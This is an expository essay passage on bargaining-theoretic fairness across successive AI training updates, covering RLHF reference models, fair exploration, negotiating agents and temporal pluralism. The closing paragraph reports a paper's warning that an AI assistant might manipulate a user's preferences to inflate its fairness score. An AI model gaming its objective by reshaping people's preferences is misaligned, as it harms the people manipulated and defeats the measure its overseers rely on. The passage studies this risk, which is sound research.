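If the developer does treat the last version as a floor, settling $S$ before $A$ under the Nash rule raises Xenia's final utility from 4.5 to 6.25, so whoever plans the releases can favour her. A proportional rule removes this influence. So does measuring every gain from one fixed baseline, because the outcome then depends only on the current options. But a fixed baseline also removes the protection of a floor, and under the Nash rule some people will lose utility when new options arrive.

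Kalai's parties can also reopen earlier choices. Retraining can change almost any behaviour of a model, but it cannot undo what earlier versions have already done. For example, a patient may have received a treatment, or a company may have built its software around an older model's responses. Later updates can divide only what remains, and even the egalitarian rule then misses trades between rounds, as it did when Xenia and Yuri had already carried out their first project.

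Gains must be comparable between people, which is difficult with preference data because raters usually just indicate which of two responses they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for such data, converts how often a rater chooses each response into a difference in score, equal to the logarithm of the odds. If Xenia prefers one response nine times out of ten, the difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If Yuri prefers the other three times out of four, it is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Adding these scores counts Xenia's preference twice as heavily as Yuri's, although she may be more consistent without caring more. A developer who rescales the scores in each round also changes the exchange rate between people's gains from one stage to the next, the same change that made staging matter under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

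Finally, the theorem assumes that the same people take part throughout and that their utilities don't change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns against assuming that a system's stakeholders will stay the same over its lifetime. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a scoring rubric that is pluralistic for one population of evaluators may not be for another.

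Newcomers are a particular problem for egalitarians. If a third person arrives when Xenia and Yuri already have 6 units each, and each update gives everyone equal gains over the last version, the newcomer will stay 6 units behind permanently. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as negotiation among principals with conflicting values, and its definition of stakeholders includes people whom a system affects only indirectly. Such people are likely to be included late, if at all.

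### Anchoring each round of training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between responses and then train a language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A common objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

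where $\pi$ gives the probability of each response $y$, $r$ is the reward, KL measures how much the new probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales them to add up to 1.

Developers who repeat this process can use the original model as the reference in every round or replace it with the latest version. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one that Xenia likes and one that Yuri likes, and the original model gives each half the time. A round of feedback from people who agree with Xenia multiplies the odds of her answer by 3, and a round from people who agree with Yuri multiplies the odds of his by 2. The formula then gives these probabilities for Xenia's answer:

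| Reference model | Xenia's round, then Yuri's | Yuri's round, then Xenia's | Two rounds for Xenia, then one for Yuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| Original, with only the newest feedback | 33% | 75% | 33% |
| Original, adding the rewards from all rounds | 60% | 60% | 82% |

If each round starts from the latest version, the order of the rounds doesn't matter, because the odds are multiplied by the same numbers either way. The number of rounds does matter, because training on the same reward for $k$ rounds has the same effect as training once with a penalty of $\beta/k$. The penalty therefore limits how far the model can move in each round but not in total. If the developer returns to the original model each time and uses only new feedback, whoever gives feedback last determines the result.

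Neither kind of reference model is a fallback in Kalai's sense. After one round of feedback from Xenia's side, the chance of Yuri's answer falls from 50 to 25 per cent, even though the penalty discourages departures from the previous model. The penalty limits how much the model changes overall, but it does not protect any particular person from a loss. To guarantee that no person or group does worse than under the previous version, the developer would have to add a separate constraint for each one.

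These calculations assume that every round reaches the optimum and that the rewards don't depend on the model being trained. In practice, raters often compare responses sampled from the current version of the model. If early rounds raise Xenia's answer to 99 per cent, two sampled responses will differ only about 2 per cent of the time, compared with half at the start. In 1,000 comparisons, Yuri's side could then express its preference about 20 times instead of 500. Early raters can therefore reduce the influence of later ones, even under a formula that ignores order.

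### Fair exploration with a fixed baseline

A system that learns from experience must try options that may turn out to be inferior, which can reduce the reward for the people who receive them. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study how groups should share this loss. They measure it as regret, the difference between the reward from a group's best available option and the reward from the option it received. Each group's baseline is the regret it would have if it learned alone with the best possible algorithm. Its gain is the regret it avoids by learning with the others.

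In their simplest example, two groups arrive equally often, and here they can belong to Xenia and Yuri. Xenia's group can receive treatment 1 or 2, and Yuri's can receive treatment 1 or 3. The average benefits are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, so treatment 1 is worse for both groups, but the algorithm has to try it often enough to find out. Regret grows with the logarithm of time. As multiples of that logarithm, the formulas give baselines of 4 for Xenia's group and about 2.86 for Yuri's, and the following gains:

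| Policy | Xenia's group | Yuri's group | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Nash rule | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.45 |
| Egalitarian rule | 1.19 | 1.19 | 2.38 |

The policy with the lowest total regret tries treatment 1 almost entirely on Xenia's group, because each trial adds 0.5 to that group's regret, compared with 0.7 for Yuri's group. Yuri's group then learns from the results without bearing that regret. Baek and Farias prove that, in their basic model, whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, minimising total regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone.

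They propose algorithms that achieve the Nash outcome instead. When they simulated the example with these benefits for 3,000 steps, the fairer algorithm increased total regret by 4.7 per cent. They also calculated long-run results for doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 5,700 patients. Three racial groups gained 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 under the policy with the lowest regret, and 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6 under the Nash rule. The total was only 0.8 per cent lower under the Nash rule. They fitted a linear model to the data and treated it as correct, so these results show how the two policies divide the burden in that model, not how real patients would fare.

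Patients arrive one at a time, but the baseline stays fixed, so a group's early gains never become part of it. The usual objection to the Nash rule, that splitting the negotiation changes the outcome, therefore doesn't apply here. It would apply if a hospital renegotiated every year and added each group's gains to its baseline.

A fixed baseline therefore weakens the case for an egalitarian rule, which can also lose much of the total gain when there are many groups. If all $G$ groups have the same best possible gain, the Nash policy achieves at least $(2\sqrt{G} - 1)/G$ of the largest total gain, which is three quarters for four groups and 19 per cent for a hundred. The guarantee for a policy that maximises the smallest gain shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/G$. These are worst cases, and in randomly generated problems where each group had access to about half of ten options, the median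 loss under the Nash rule was between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent.

### An agent that aims for equal gains

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built an AI negotiator that explicitly targets Kalai's egalitarian rule. It sells a used car and will accept no less than \$12,500, while the buyer will pay no more than \$13,500. Neither knows the other's limit. A price of \$13,000 would give both sides equal gains. The agent estimates how much there is to share, calculates the egalitarian outcome and searches moves suggested by a language model for an offer that leads towards it. After each exchange, it updates the estimate and repeats the process.

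In 100 simulated negotiations with GPT-4 as the buyer, the two sides' gains differed by about \$120 on average, and more than half of the deals were exactly equal. Without the search, the average difference was about \$360. With six other sellers, including GPT-4, the average differences ranged from \$530 to \$880. Thirty people then bargained with both the agent and GPT-4. The average difference was about \$300 with the agent and \$610 with GPT-4, and people rated the two about equally human-like. Shea and Yu excluded conversations in which the agent misread or misstated a price, GPT-4 sold below its limit, or a person walked away from a profitable deal, so the comparison omits some failures that would occur in actual use.

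At each stage of the negotiation, the agent re-estimates the surplus from the gap between its own last offer and the higher of the buyer's offer and its own limit. These stages differ from Kalai's because an offer is not an agreement and doesn't raise anyone's fallback. Suppose the agent has asked for \$14,750, its limit is \$12,500, and the buyer has offered \$12,000. If the agent offers the midpoint between \$14,750 and \$12,500, which is \$13,625, and the buyer doesn't move, the next midpoint is about \$13,060, and the one after that is about \$12,780. At that price the buyer would gain \$720 and the seller only \$280, even though the agent aimed for equal gains every time. The real agent's search doesn't always pick the midpoint, but Shea and Yu acknowledge that an opponent could exploit its strategy. They prove that the strategy reaches the egalitarian outcome on average only if both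 sides have unbiased estimates of the surplus and the opponent's own target satisfies symmetry, weak Pareto optimality and monotonicity.

### Weights that follow predictions

A utilitarian developer might hope to avoid problems with fallbacks by fixing a weight for each person and maximising the same weighted sum in every update. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that this can be inefficient when people have different beliefs.

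In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance of looking green. Bob believes the reverse. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake whichever colour it sees, and each expects 20. But both would prefer a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$.

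The general result follows from the fact that every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of what the owners expect *before* the robot starts. If we divide this sum according to what the robot may observe, the part for an observation $o$ is

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2 P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o],$$

where $P_i$ and $\mathbb{E}_i$ are person $i$'s own probabilities and expectations. The effective weight on each person is therefore the initial weight multiplied by the probability that this person gave to what the robot actually observed. After a red reading, equal weights become nine to one in Alice's favour. After three independent readings of this kind, they would be 729 to one. If everyone has the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's and Myerson's theorems.

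*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested such a policy in a small grid world with two goals. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal's beliefs gave those successes a probability of $0.8^8$, or about 0.17, so that principal's relative weight had fallen by a factor of about six. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had been certain that this would not happen, so that principal's weight dropped to zero after a single step.

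Desai and colleagues note that a principal who is losing may want to end the cooperation. They estimated what the second principal would expect to get at each point in the successful world, which stayed high until the agent changed direction and then fell sharply. A guaranteed minimum at each update would protect the loser but also undo the bet. If Bob could insist on half a cake after a red reading, and Alice after a green one, the robot would always split the cake and both would be back to expecting 20. Critch leaves fallbacks as an open problem, along with the incentive to misreport beliefs and utilities.

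A later objection is that people may agree to such a policy only because at least one of them is wrong. Pitis points out that the bargain is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than its principals, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together instead. In the cake example, if the robot's designers know that red and green are equally likely, they can see that each owner's true expectation is 15 from the bet and 20 from splitting the cake. Mongin and Pivato's gamble raised the same doubt about unanimity. But imposing the designers' probabilities requires the owners to trust the designers, and two countries sharing an AI system might not.

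### Weights that follow patience

Weights also shift when people discount the future differently, as they did with Xenia's and Yuri's discount factors. Pitis illustrates the cost of ignoring this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and loses only 10 per cent of its value per day. If the agent gives the two objectives equal weight today, its plans have these values:

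| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent resets to equal weights tomorrow, it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. A developer who retrains a system from scratch with equal weights in every round could make the same mistake.

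If the agent instead lets the weights shift, after one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, and working is now better. The agent then keeps to its original plan, but the first day's preferences control all later ones. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and considers it a strong reason not to insist on consistency over long periods, since later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

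His compromise is to mix inherited weights with fresh ones at each step:

$$\text{new weight}_i = \eta \times \text{inherited weight}_i \times \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} + (1 - \eta) \times \text{fresh weight}_i.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor for objective $i$, $\gamma$ is the agent's own, and $\eta$ sets how much the past counts. Pitis tests this in a version of the example where preferences gradually change to favour occasional play. With $\eta = 0$, the agent plays for five days and then every tenth day, a plan worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 by the same standards. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This last plan is only about 3 per cent below the best value by the first day's standards, and it eventually follows the later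 preferences. Pitis leaves open how to choose the agent's own discount factor, which he regards as a moral question.

### Which decisions belong together

So far the parties have been people or groups, but designers could also ask how a system should act when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories themselves as the parties to a bargain. Their work is about moral choice in general and not AI. They use a version of the Nash rule in which each theory's gain is raised to the power of the credence, or degree of belief, that the decision-maker has in it:

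$$(u_1 - d_1)^{p_1} \times \dots \times (u_n - d_n)^{p_n}.$$

The disagreement point is harder to interpret here, because there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider as candidates each theory's worst available outcome, a lottery in which each theory's chance of being put in charge equals the credence in it, and an independent default such as doing nothing.

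Another difficulty, called the problem of small worlds, is whether to bargain over each decision separately or over many at once. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and faces two decisions, each with two options. The options in the first decision are worth (10, 0) and (0, 1) by the two theories' standards, and those in the second are worth (1, 0) and (0, 10). If each theory's worst outcome is the baseline, the Nash rule prescribes a fair coin toss in each decision, for an expected total of (5.5, 5.5). If the decisions are bundled, the rule follows each theory in the decision where its stakes are higher, for a total of (10, 10).

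This matters for successive updates because whoever decides what goes into one update also decides which trades are possible. A weighted sum avoids the problem, since it selects (10, 10) either way, but it needs a common scale for the theories. The main rival to bargaining, maximising expected choiceworthiness, uses such a sum to average how good each option is according to each theory. The 2019 draft tentatively judges bargaining inferior to at least one version of that approach, while the later journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a different kind of internal bargaining, in which each theory's representative starts with a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. With either kind of bargaining, bundling decisions over time creates a further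 problem when credences change, because an old bargain may require concessions to a theory that the person no longer believes.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) adapts the fairness checks from *Remembering to Be Fair* to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. It proposes "temporal pluralism", in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. In the paper's example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The assistant counts how often each friend has eaten at a preferred type of restaurant, checks the counts after every ten dinners, and multiplies together the counts from every check.

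With only Xenia and Yuri and 20 dinners, booking ten of Xenia's restaurants followed by ten of Yuri's gives counts of (10, 0) after ten dinners and (10, 10) after 20, so the score is 0. Alternating between them gives (5, 5) and then (10, 10), so the score is 2,500.

Klassen and colleagues also warn that an AI system may change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. People with similar preferences are easier to please, so the system could have an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. If the assistant persuaded Yuri to like Xenia's restaurants before the first dinner, it could book those restaurants every time and reach counts of (10, 10) and then (20, 20). The score would rise from 2,500 to 40,000, whether or not the change was good for Yuri.
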